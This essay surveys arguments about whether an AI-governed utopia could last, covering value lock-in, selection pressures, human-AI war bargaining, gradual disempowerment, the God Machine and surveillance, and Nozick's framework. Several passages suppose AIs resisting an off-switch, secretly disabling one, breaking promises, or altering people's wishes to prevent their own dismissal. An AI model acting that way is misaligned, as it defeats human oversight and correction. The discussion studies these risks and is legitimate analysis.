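Natural disasters are a smaller threat. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk that one will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilization no sturdier than ours would have a 99.9% chance of surviving natural disasters for a thousand years, and a 37% chance of surviving them for a million. A civilization of AIs would do better. The worst volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts kill mainly by filling the sky with dust, which stops crops from growing. AIs with nuclear power don't need crops,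 and they can't catch diseases. But a disaster could leave the order in place and still kill all the people it existed to serve, so a utopia would have to protect its inhabitants as carefully as its computers.

| Part of the argument | How confident Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are |
|---|---|
| Storing values | The argument "seems solid" |
| Aligning AI with them | Less certain, but probably achievable with enough time and effort |
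| Preventing drift | Less certain, but more likely than not that an institution could remove almost all drift from within |
| Stopping rivals and surviving disasters | The argument "seems solid", except against alien civilizations |

They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which would be more than enough for a thousand-year utopia. They give at least a 20% probability that stability for a trillion years is feasible, and think it more likely than not if no aliens interfere. They admit that they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. All four parts of the argument also have to hold at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 66%.

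Some people doubt forecasts that an AI-run order could last thousands of years because no order in history has lasted that long. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in a slot. If technology removed the causes of past upheavals, a long history of change would be weak evidence that change would continue. This is a good reply to someone who relies on history alone, but it doesn't show that technology will remove those causes.

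### Any values will do

This argument applies to bad values as well as good ones. An institution could use the same methods to preserve democracy, enforce a ban on certain weapons, or compel everyone to revere one religion. The result is stability by force, because the order survives whether or not people want it to. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to copy his own mind in the 1950s. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him, and without outside interference the regime might never have ended.

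A future dictator might not need force for long, because he could fill the world with subjects who sincerely approved of him and did not need watching. According to Forethought, most beings that people create after advanced AI will probably be AIs, whose preferences designers can choose, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too.

Even well-meaning founders could preserve a mistake. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill argued against aiming for a specific utopia because nobody knows enough about what the best future would be, and locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before people can see them. If the founders in the earlier example had succeeded in 1800, women might never have gained the vote.

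Rulers could also make their rule permanent without setting out to, because an institution can use each secure period to prepare a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, a world government secures itself for 10 years, then another 20, then another 40, and so on. Its leaders would need a plan only for the first 10 years, and at the end of each period they would have the same reasons to hold on to power as before.

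The possibility of permanence endangers even a society that doesn't want it. Holden Karnofsky, who has written a series of essays on how AI could make this the most important century in history, points out that an open society can close at any time and might then never reopen. Suppose an open utopia has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of falling under a permanent tyranny. Over a thousand years, the chance of that happening is about 63%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from taking over for good. A utopia that made a few protections permanent might therefore be more likely to last than one that refused to make anything permanent.

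### Selection for whatever spreads

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that natural selection would disturb a future like the one in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, where technology can provide almost anything. Evolution requires only that some individuals reproduce faster than others and that the traits that help them do so pass to their descendants. An AI that could copy itself would meet both conditions. Its descendants might multiply until they filled the available space, and even people with no interest in reproducing would have to compete with them for resources. Schwitzgebel guesses that any future without such competition would be unstable, because a single such lineage would be enough to restart the competition.

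Over thousands of years, a small advantage in growth would be enough for a rare lineage of AIs to become common. If one AI in a billion founds a lineage that grows 1% a year faster than the rest of the population, that lineage will make up half the population after ln(1,000,000,000) / ln(1.01) years, or about 2,080 years. With a 10% advantage, this takes about 220 years.

The main reply is that a dominant institution could stop such a lineage from starting. Biological evolution depends on copying errors, and digital error correction could reduce these almost to zero. Different experiences might still make AIs develop differently, but supervisors could look for any trait that was spreading and reset the AIs that had it. They would have plenty of time to do this, because with a 1% advantage, the lineage in the example would take almost 1,400 years to grow from one in a billion to one in a thousand.

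This reply is convincing for an institution that keeps track of every AI, but not for a society that lets AIs copy themselves freely. It is also weaker for a lineage of AIs that has left for another star, where no one keeps track of them. A dominant institution might restrict space travel partly for this reason. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect the competition to be violent, since evolution often rewards cooperation. But even friendly competition could gradually replace a utopia's values with whichever ones spread fastest.

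### Several powers instead of one

If no single institution dominates the world, rival societies could keep overturning one another. Robin Hanson disputes the idea of lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) and emphasizes this kind of competition. Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* summarizes an earlier criticism from Hanson's blog. It predicts that population will grow until people have to work constantly to survive, so the future will belong almost entirely to beings who do little but work.

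Karnofsky agrees that competition between societies is the source of change most likely to outlast new technology, but gives three reasons it might end. The first group to automate scientific research could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress, and so gain control of the Earth. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy instead. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled a place first could keep it. He adds that unending competition could itself be a kind of lock-in, since the most aggressive and hard-working would predictably win.

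MacAskill thinks two countries could make a permanent treaty by having an AI enforce it in both. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require much better ways of reading an AI's goals than exist now. He also discusses the possibility that defence will stay easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them. Such an advantage would last only if nobody ever invented a weapon that could overcome the defences, perhaps because there was nothing left to invent.

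Neither a treaty nor a strong defence would necessarily produce a good society. Either one can preserve whatever each power has when the competition stops, including a dictatorship.

### War between people and AI

An AI guardian might fail, but it could also be a party to the conflict. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to AIs that have roughly human abilities and whose goals conflict with ours. As in wars between states, both sides would usually do better with a deal than with a fight, but Goldstein argues that three familiar obstacles to a deal would be unusually large.

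One reason people and AIs might fight rather than negotiate is that they disagree about who would win. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice exam into a chance of victory. There have been no earlier wars between people and AIs to learn from, and the two sides might analyse the same evidence differently. People who think of AIs as obedient tools might put their own chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

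Shifting power is another. AIs tend to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may eventually improve themselves. Suppose people and AIs must divide resources worth 100 in this decade and 100 in the next. People would have an 80% chance of winning a war now, but only a 20% chance in the next decade. A war would destroy a fifth of the remaining resources, and the winner would keep the rest. If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 160 = 128. If they wait, the AIs need only give them 16 in the next decade, because that is all people could then expect from a war (0.2 × 80). Even if the AIs gave people all 100 in this decade, people would get only 116 from peace, so they would do better to attack. The AIs would much prefer peace, which would give them 84 instead of the 32 they could expect from a war now. They would gladly promise people a larger share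 later, but nothing could force them to keep that promise.

Some obvious compromises would make this worse. If people demanded an off-switch, any AI that agreed would lose much of its bargaining power. If people let AIs improve themselves a little, they would be accepting a small shift in power toward the AIs.

The third obstacle makes a war harder to limit once it has begun. Enemies often restrain themselves by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a river or the line between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these "focal points", because each side can expect the other to notice them without discussing it. They work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AIs might have no cities or civilians, and their data centres might be in human cities, so people couldn't attack them without killing other people.

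Goldstein limits this argument to AIs of roughly human power. He says the model doesn't apply to dramatically stronger systems, which would lose almost nothing by fighting, just as it doesn't apply to people stepping on anthills. It also doesn't apply to an aligned AI, whose goals don't conflict with those of the people it serves, though other people might object to them. The danger is greatest on the way to an AI-run utopia, when AIs are strong enough to fight and people are still strong enough to attack them first.

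Goldstein's evidence that AIs might have conflicting goals comes partly from existing systems. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that it had trained to be sociable, and within a day it was posting racist messages. Google DeepMind's lists of documented alignment failures have almost 100 entries. Such failures are better evidence about current training methods than about a superintelligence that was already aligned. But they are relevant to whether anyone will manage to build one, especially if developers use today's AIs to design and test their successors.

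### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control without any AI disobeying them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to pass them on. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies could neglect people and still thrive. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what could happen, because they depend less on taxes and can give less attention to their citizens.

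Competition would drive the change. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that let AIs decide, and a country that insisted on human officers might lose a war. Kulveit and colleagues think people would find the change hard to resist, because each remedy puts more pressure on another institution. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. People would have money to spend, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

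In the milder of two possible outcomes, people live comfortably but have less and less influence over what happens. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs in a world that is richer than ever. Aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent either outcome, because both could happen even if every AI followed its instructions faithfully.

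In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an army of loyal AIs can't stage a coup. But replacing human soldiers with such an army also removes a safeguard, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, as Kulveit and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A constitution could therefore become more secure while people's lives grew worse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the danger but ignore feedback that could slow or reverse it, such as protests, new laws and changes in public opinion. People also respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. In the same way, the belief that AI is about to take over could provoke a social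 upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before any AI was capable of taking over.

The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the change and organize against it, and they give reasons to doubt it. But those reasons show that resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail. Jedlička argues persuasively that the future could branch in ways we would miss by projecting a steady trend. Anyone hoping for a peaceful transition to utopia can take only limited comfort from this, because resistance may itself lead to serious conflict. Resistance would also work best early, while employers and armies still needed people.

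An aligned superintelligence that ruled the whole world could avoid much of this. It could stop companies and countries from competing to replace people, and it would look after people because that was its goal, whether or not it needed them. But their welfare would depend entirely on that goal staying the same. If the goal changed, people could not push back by refusing to work, pay taxes or serve in the army, because they would no longer be doing those things.

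## Would a society kept peaceful by control still be a utopia?

Even if an AI ruler kept the same benevolent goals for thousands of years, people might object to how it kept the peace. It could prevent crimes without altering anyone's mind, or it could change what people want.

Suppose a man plans to poison a city's reservoir. The table lists four ways an AI could stop him, in order of how much they intrude on him.

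| Means of control | What the AI does | What he keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the act | Puts a locked cover over the reservoir | His privacy, his wishes and all his other options |
| Watching for it | Films everyone and stops him on his way | His wishes and his other options, but little privacy |
| Shaping his choices | Makes sure he never comes across a poison or a recipe | His wishes, though he may not know what options he has lost |
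| Changing his motive | Removes his wish to poison anyone | Whatever wishes the AI leaves alone |

A method that reaches further into a person's mind isn't always worse. Many people would rather have the AI remove one murderer's wish to kill than film everybody at home. It also matters whether people know about the control. Anyone can see a cover on a reservoir, but a man whose motives the AI has altered may think he changed his own mind. If the AI had openly tried to persuade him instead, he could have rejected its arguments.

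### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a computer, the "God Machine", that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape. The person then changes their mind or forgets the idea. The machine leaves people free to commit lesser wrongs, such as petty theft.

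Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, ask whether anything justifies the revulsion most people feel at the idea of a machine that makes murder and torture impossible. They say that such a machine may never exist. They accept that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself, so the machine may do it only to prevent something worse. Laws already forbid murder and torture, and the machine would ensure that nobody becomes a victim of either, while leaving people most of their other freedoms.

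*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* reviews the wider debate about altering people's moral behaviour, in which philosophers disagree about whether to trade freedom for better behaviour. DeGrazia warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, since good behaviour matters a great deal even when it isn't free. Bronstein doubts that moral perfection would be worth the loss of autonomy.

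Persson and Savulescu also compare their machine with the Christian God. Billions of people believe that God knows their every thought, and they don't complain that he violates their privacy. He could also prevent the torture of a child, but he doesn't. Believers may answer that they trust God to be perfectly good, whereas a machine might malfunction. Persson and Savulescu reply that a God who permits such torture may not be perfectly good, but this gives no reason to trust a machine.

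### The freedom to fall

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) argues that people can know what is good and still choose not to do it. If they lost that freedom, he argues, doing good would no longer be a choice, and so there would be no virtue in it. He takes this main objection from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made human beings able to resist temptation but "free to fall".

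*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* points out in reply to Harris that people may have the capacity to be good but often fail to use it. Milton's line therefore doesn't show that people need no help.

Persson and Savulescu answer the point about virtue with an example adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which your brain contains a mechanism that would stop you from deciding to do wrong. You weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing, so the mechanism never operates. You seem to deserve as much praise as someone without it, because you made the same decision for the same reasons. Most people under the God Machine would be in this position, since most people never try to murder anyone.

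Harris compares living under such control to sitting in a room without knowing that the door is locked. You aren't free to leave, whether or not you want to. Persson and Savulescu reply that if you want to stay and never try the door, you stay freely. Both claims can be true. You decide to stay yourself, which is enough for you to deserve credit for it, but you still can't leave.

Harris (2016) argues in *Moral Blindness* that losing an option can harm people who never try to use it. Suppose an official secretly cancels your passport, and you die without trying to travel. Or suppose a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her suffering becomes unbearable, and the God Machine replaces them with sugar pills. She may die naturally without finding out, but she has still lost control over something important to her.

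These examples are persuasive because people have good reasons to want the freedom to travel or to decide when to die. It is harder to say what a decent person loses when she can no longer torture anyone. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that Harris has to explain why the freedom to fall is worth more than the good behaviour that people would gain by giving it up.

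Harris also objects that people would stop learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from small wrongs, and that nobody could learn enough from an atrocity to justify it. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes parents torturing their little daughter and then asks why anyone should need to know good and evil when the knowledge requires so much suffering.

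But a decent person would also lose evidence of his own decency. Because the machine works unnoticed, a man who has never hurt anyone couldn't tell whether he was decent or the machine had stopped him, and neither could his wife. They might trust him to be harmless, but they would have less reason to trust his character. This is a real loss, though probably a smaller one than the harm from the murders and rapes the machine would prevent.

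### One person who could end everything

The God Machine would prevent crimes that societies have always survived, but the case for control is stronger if a single crime could end civilization. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, say that people can already wipe out life on Earth and that moral education probably isn't enough to stop them.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) develops this concern into an argument for surveillance. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the materials.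 Somebody would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, or out of curiosity.

According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features.

1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what they do.
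2. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People have a wide range of motives. Many are largely selfish, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

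Surveillance matters most when a black ball lets one person or a small group do the damage. If the danger came instead from states that gained by attacking first, or from countries that refused to cut their emissions, an AI that ruled the world could deal with it by enforcing agreements, without constant surveillance.

Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much, unless someone re-engineered human nature worldwide. He thinks the apocalyptic residual plausibly includes more than one person in a million, or over 10,000 people in a population of ten billion. Suppose there are exactly 10,000, and an AI persuades half of them to give up their plans. If one attacker is enough to devastate civilization, this doesn't help. If 8,000 are needed, it does. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new technology would require, so suppose the number is equally likely to be in each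 tenfold range from 1 to 10,000. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number is between 5,000 and 10,000, and the probability of that is

log₁₀(2) / 4 ≈ 7.5%.

Bostrom's own rough estimate is a reduction in risk of 5% or 10%.

He therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send a drone. If the system cost about $140 per person each year, it would take less than 1% of world output. It could also nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. Governments would have to build it before they needed it, because a dangerous discovery might give them only hours or days to react.

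Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should build a system of mass surveillance. He deliberately leaves aside most of the arguments against it, but he warns that it could protect dictators from rebellion and make people cautious and conventional.

One criticism is that surveillance might not be reliable enough to solve the problem. Suppose 10,000 attackers each try once, and any success would end civilization. A system that stopped 99.99% of attempts would have only a 37% chance of stopping them all. For a 90% chance, it could miss no more than about one attempt in 95,000. A superintelligence might be this reliable if an attack took weeks to prepare, but perhaps not if it took a few seconds.

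Such a system would also harm innocent people. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that rate, locking up 10,000 plotters would mean locking up a million innocent people.

A third objection concerns who would control the system. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), a critique of Savulescu and Persson, Robert Sparrow asks why people who can't handle dangerous technologies should be trusted with one that alters behaviour. The question applies equally to universal surveillance. An AI that watched everyone without human officers would prevent some abuses, but somebody would still have to build it and choose its goals.

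Bostrom's argument for surveillance is strongest once a black-ball technology exists and there is no defence against it. Before then, the argument depends on how likely such a technology is. Suppose surveillance would reduce the chance of devastation by ten percentage points but increase the chance of permanent tyranny by fifteen. If the two outcomes were equally bad, building the system would be a mistake.

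### Is a kind master still a master?

Sparrow's main objection to the God Machine is political and draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican view of freedom as "non-domination". On this view, people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does.

Pettit imagines a slave with a kind master who never interferes with him. The slave can do whatever he likes, but only as long as his master stays kind. Most people would say he isn't free. Sparrow thinks the God Machine's subjects are in the same position. The machine changes their motives only to prevent grave wrongs, but it could use the same technique to make them want anything.

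Persson and Savulescu reject comparisons with slavery because laws also restrict people, and nobody calls the citizens of a decent state slaves. Pettit agrees that laws need not dominate people, but only if those who make and enforce them have to answer to the public. The disagreement is partly about what would stop the machine from restricting people further.

If the machine could only follow a fixed program, it would be more like a lock than a master, and the possible masters would be the people who could reprogram it. But Harris argues that any real God Machine would have to think for itself, so its designers couldn't rely on it to keep to their program. A superintelligence would think for itself, so Pettit's objection applies to it directly.

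The objection would be weaker if people could dismiss the AI, since someone who can dismiss his master at any time is hardly a slave. But people have this power only if they can find out what the AI is doing, decide freely whether to keep it, remove it even if it resists, and live without it afterwards. If the AI had secretly disabled its off-switch, people might believe they could dismiss it when they could not. A majority's power to dismiss the AI would also do little to protect a minority that the majority wanted it to control.

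The more deeply an AI controls people, the less useful their power to dismiss it becomes. Locks leave people free to organize against the AI. Universal surveillance lets it identify the organizers early. An AI that shapes people's choices can hide the alternatives to its rule, and one that changes their motives can remove the wish to dismiss it.

Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the God Machine and decide which borderline acts it should prevent. But the assembly could never allow the torture or killing of innocent people who hadn't consented, and it could never forbid certain other acts. If its members were about to decide otherwise, the machine would interfere. A ban on torture is easy to support, but the machine enforcing it could also change legislators' minds about other things.

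If people had the real power to dismiss the AI, its rule would be less secure. If they voted every ten years, and each vote had a 1% chance of removing the AI, it would have a 37% chance of ruling for a thousand years. The society might survive the AI's removal, but only if people still knew how to govern themselves.

### Contentment produced by conditioning

People might never want to dismiss an AI that had raised them to love its rule. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society of this kind. The World State grows embryos in bottles and divides them into castes, stunting those that will do the simplest work. Sleeping children hear the same slogans thousands of times, and adults take a drug called soma whenever they feel unhappy. Almost everyone is content. John, an outsider who grew up on a reservation, rejects all this and claims the right to be unhappy.

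The World State's citizens really are happy, so someone who thinks that only pleasure matters will find it hard to object. Others can object to how the state produces that happiness, but they have to explain how conditioning differs from an ordinary upbringing, since no child chooses the influences that form her wishes.

Sparrow answers with an idea from Jürgen Habermas. A teacher uses language and should be able to give reasons for what she teaches, so a pupil may eventually answer back and change the teacher's mind. Someone who alters a child's brain directly treats the child as an object, and the only question is whether the method works. Sparrow thinks this difference matters even if both methods have the same effect on the brain. Huxley's slogans use words, but the sleeping children can't question them, so the slogans are closer to brain surgery than to teaching.

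Ordinary parents also repeat slogans and don't always give reasons, so a more practical test is whether people can later reject what they learned. If some of them do, and can live by their new views without punishment, their upbringing has left them some freedom. If nobody ever does, either the values are very convincing or the upbringing has made people unable to question them.

People can lose something important without feeling deprived, so asking them whether they do is not enough to show that a controlled society is a utopia. Harris imagines a God Machine that decides beauty and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, so it engineers all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. The children wouldn't know what they were missing, but they would have lost a great deal. Savulescu and Persson's machine is not permitted to do this.

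Conditioning would also tempt a ruler who cared only about order. Sparrow suspects that making people docile would be much easier than making them act for the right reasons.

### When people resent control

Most of these objections deny that a controlled society would be a utopia, without showing that it would break down.

| Objection | Would the society be unstable? | Would it fail to be a utopia? |
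|---|---|---|
| Virtue needs the freedom to fall | Not for this reason | Yes, if that freedom matters more than preventing grave crimes |
| A kind master is still a master | Not unless people resist | Yes, unless they can really dismiss the AI |
| Conditioned contentment hides a loss | No, conditioning may make it more stable | Yes, unless only pleasure matters |
| Surveillance would miss some attackers | Yes, if a few attacks could devastate it | Only if an attack succeeds or the fear of one spoils people's lives |
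| A bad ruler could take over the system | Peace might last, but good government would not | Yes, once it happened |

People who resent a social order they think is unjust may threaten its stability by refusing to cooperate with it or attacking it. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found that many people did less for a partner who forced them to contribute a minimum than for one who trusted them. The stakes in this experiment were small, and people who resent a partner don't necessarily rebel against a government. But surveillance can backfire even if it makes very few people violent.

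Suppose 100 people in a city of a million each plan an attack, and a new surveillance system stops 90% of attacks. If nobody resents the system, ten attacks succeed instead of 100. But if resentment leads more than 900 other residents (0.09% of the city) to plan attacks too, more than 100 will succeed, and the city will be less safe than before.

The God Machine could stop resentful people from killing anyone, but it would still let them commit lesser wrongs. They could refuse to pay taxes or ignore officials' orders, and if enough did, the government could fall without violence. To save the government, the machine would have to treat disobedience as a grave wrong. It would then be protecting its own order as well as potential victims, and people would have better grounds for resenting it.

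An AI could escape this cycle by preventing resentment from forming, as the World State tries to do. Mustapha Mond, one of its rulers, says the World State once settled Cyprus with 22,000 people from the highest caste and left them to govern themselves. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the World State to take over again. The story explains why Mond thinks peace requires the state to make citizens who fit their places, though Huxley invented it, so it isn't evidence about real people. Mond sends the few who don't fit to distant islands, where they can live with others like themselves.

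## What design would give a utopia the best chance of lasting?

Some writers have proposed utopias of many separate communities, where people who want different things live apart and a central power stops them from attacking one another. Others would fix only the procedure by which a society changes and leave everything else open. Neither kind of design needs people to agree about how to live, but each has at least one rule that nobody may break and that someone has to enforce.

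### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick asks readers to suppose they can create any world by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so they can leave for worlds of their own. The creator may not decide what the inhabitants want, because he could then make them love the world he had given them. Nozick calls a world stable if nobody in it can imagine another stable world they would rather live in.

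Real people can't create worlds, but they can found and join communities, which Nozick calls associations. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader correspondingly defines an association as stable if none of its members can imagine another one that they believe to be stable and would rather belong to. Such an association is a utopia for its members. A prison that stood for a thousand years would not be stable in this sense, because the prisoners would rather be somewhere else.

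According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick thought people were too varied for any one community to be ideal for everyone. He lists about forty people, including Socrates, Picasso and Frank Sinatra, and asks whether one kind of life would be best for all of them. As Bader points out, even two people who both value liberty and equality may need different communities if they weigh those values differently.

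In Nozick's framework, no community may use force to recruit people or, with one exception, to keep them. Communities can differ in almost every other way. A community may ban alcohol or private property if its members are free to leave. The 2009 blog post *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* makes the general point in its title. A "minimal state" enforces the rule and does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud.

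The exception concerns contracts. Suppose a woman signs an agreement to stay in a community for twenty years and changes her mind after five. Under Nozick's theory of rights, the community may hold her to it. But by his definition, the community stops being a utopia for her as soon as she would rather leave, so Bader concludes that the two parts of the book conflict.

The definition also covers only a community's institutions. People whose harvest has failed may be miserable and still think no other institutions would serve them better.

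### Three people who can leave

The right to leave can make a community hard to hold together. Suppose A, B and C can live together or apart. Anyone living alone produces nothing, any two together produce 90, and all three together produce 120. They produce the most by staying together, and an equal split gives each of them 40. But A and B could leave and have 45 each. C would then have nothing, and could offer A 50 of the 90 that the two of them would produce together, keeping 40. B would then have a reason to make C a better offer, and so on.

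No other division of the 120 solves this. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three shares, every pair must get at least the 90 it could have by leaving:

*a* + *b* ≥ 90, *a* + *c* ≥ 90, *b* + *c* ≥ 90.

Adding these up gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 270, so the three must produce at least 135 between them. If they produce only 120, some pair always gains by leaving.

If the three produce 150 together, an equal split gives each of them 50. Any pair then has 100 and would lose by leaving. Some unequal splits are also stable. A can take as much as 60, because B and C still get 90 together, but if A takes more, they will leave.

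Greater wealth doesn't necessarily help, because the three need at least one and a half times as much as a pair could produce. If an AI made everyone ten times as productive, the three would produce 1,200 and a pair could produce 900, so the three would still fall short of the 1,350 they need. In the original case, an AI could make up the shortfall by paying the three a subsidy of 15 for as long as they stayed together.

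Nozick's definition counts only alternatives that people believe to be stable. When the three produce 120, a pair that breaks away is also unstable, because the third person can tempt one of them back. If A and B foresee this, they may stay where they are. An AI could therefore help hold the group together by truthfully explaining the danger. But people may also stay because they wrongly believe that a better community would fall apart, and Bader says that their community is then stable but not a utopia.

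The right to leave gives little protection to people whom nobody wants. If C becomes too ill to add anything to what A and B produce, A and B lose nothing by leaving with their 90. C can also leave, but has nowhere better to go.

### When staying is not a sign of contentment

Suppose that moving costs each person 5. If A and B left, they would each have 40, the same as their equal share of the 120 if they stayed, so they have no reason to leave. The community now looks stable, although A and B would still rather live without C. Bader argues that this kind of stability doesn't make a community a utopia, because it depends on the cost of moving rather than on its members' approval.

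People may also stay in a place they don't prefer because they are weak-willed or can't coordinate. A thousand villagers might all want to live by the sea, but none wants to go first. A superintelligence could help by finding out how many would go if the others did, and moving them all for free. This would be more than a minimal state does, and Bader thinks a larger state may sometimes come closer to Nozick's utopia than the minimal state Nozick defended.

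But making it easier to leave can break up communities that some of their members love. Certain Jewish prayers require ten adults, so if one member of a congregation of ten moves away, the other nine can no longer say them together. An AI could do the work of the community's doctor or baker, but it could not count as the tenth worshipper. Bader notes that if the aim is to satisfy as many people as possible, there is a case for forcing one person to stay so that the others can have the community they want. Nozick's rule against coercion forbids this, so communities in his framework would probably form and dissolve often, though the framework itself might last much longer than any of them.

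An association can also meet the definition of stable no matter how its members came to be satisfied. Bader observes that a ruler could meet it by killing or brainwashing everyone who was dissatisfied. Nozick rules out both in his theory of rights, but not in his definition of utopia. A design that gives power to a superintelligence therefore needs separate rules against changing people's wishes to fit their surroundings.

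### Imperialists, missionaries and everyone else

Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopian by how they treat people who disagree with them. Suppose Ruth, Paul and Mark all want to live where everyone keeps the Sabbath. Ruth is an existential utopian, who is content if one such village exists and she can live there. Paul is a missionary utopian, who wants the whole world to keep the Sabbath but would use only persuasion. Mark is an imperialistic utopian, who would use the police to force everyone to keep it.

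Ruth and Paul have good reason to support the framework, but Mark will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with him. Bader argues that it is still fair to him, because it restricts what he does without outlawing his kind of community. Mark may run a village by his own rules if its members are willing. He may also want to rule other villages, but he may not force his rules on them.

Bader treats Mark's wishes differently because they are about other people's communities, and such wishes can't all be satisfied together. Mark wants his neighbours to keep the Sabbath, for example, and they don't want to. People's wishes about their own communities can in principle all be satisfied at once. If a utopia has to be best for each person in it, it can satisfy only wishes of that kind.

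Mark may reply that the framework imposes its own ideal on him. Bader accepts this and says that any framework imposes something on people who would prefer another. The people it imposes on include more than would-be conquerors. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that many people have preferences about what happens in the world and not only about their own lives. Like Mark, someone who objects to suffering in a distant community has a preference about how other people live.

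Nozick's framework would therefore be stable among people like Ruth, and probably Paul, because they would accept it, but people like Mark would have to be forced to comply. It would break down if one community became stronger than the state, or if imperialists took control of the state. A superintelligence could make it very unlikely that any community would become stronger than the state, but it would make imperialist control of the state far more dangerous.

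### Archipelago

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a similar world whose central power does more. Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians start one community, and people who want to lose weight start another, where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts at work. Each community has a charter and chooses its own government, which can even be an absolute monarchy.

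A united government called UniGov enforces a few rules on all of them:

- No community may invade another, and a shared army stops any that tries.
- No community may damage the others indirectly, for example by emitting too much carbon.
- Each community decides how much outside information to let in, so people who reject modern technology can keep out television.
- Anyone may leave. A person who goes to a UniGov embassy gets a free ticket to another community.
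- People who exploit a community may have to pay extra tax. An example is parents who move somewhere with excellent, expensive schools and leave when their children have finished.

UniGov also has special duties towards children. Apart from these rules, communities may change in whatever way they like.

Alexander expects that the right to leave would discourage oppression as well as rescue its victims. If workers can go to a better employer on the next island, a factory's owners have to treat them well or close. This works only while the owners need workers. If AI did all the work, leaving would still help the people who left, but it would put no pressure on the rulers.

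Alexander doubts that many people would go. Americans can easily move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs, friends and relatives where they are. A superintelligence could give people who moved a new home and job, but it couldn't replace the friends and relatives who chose to stay.

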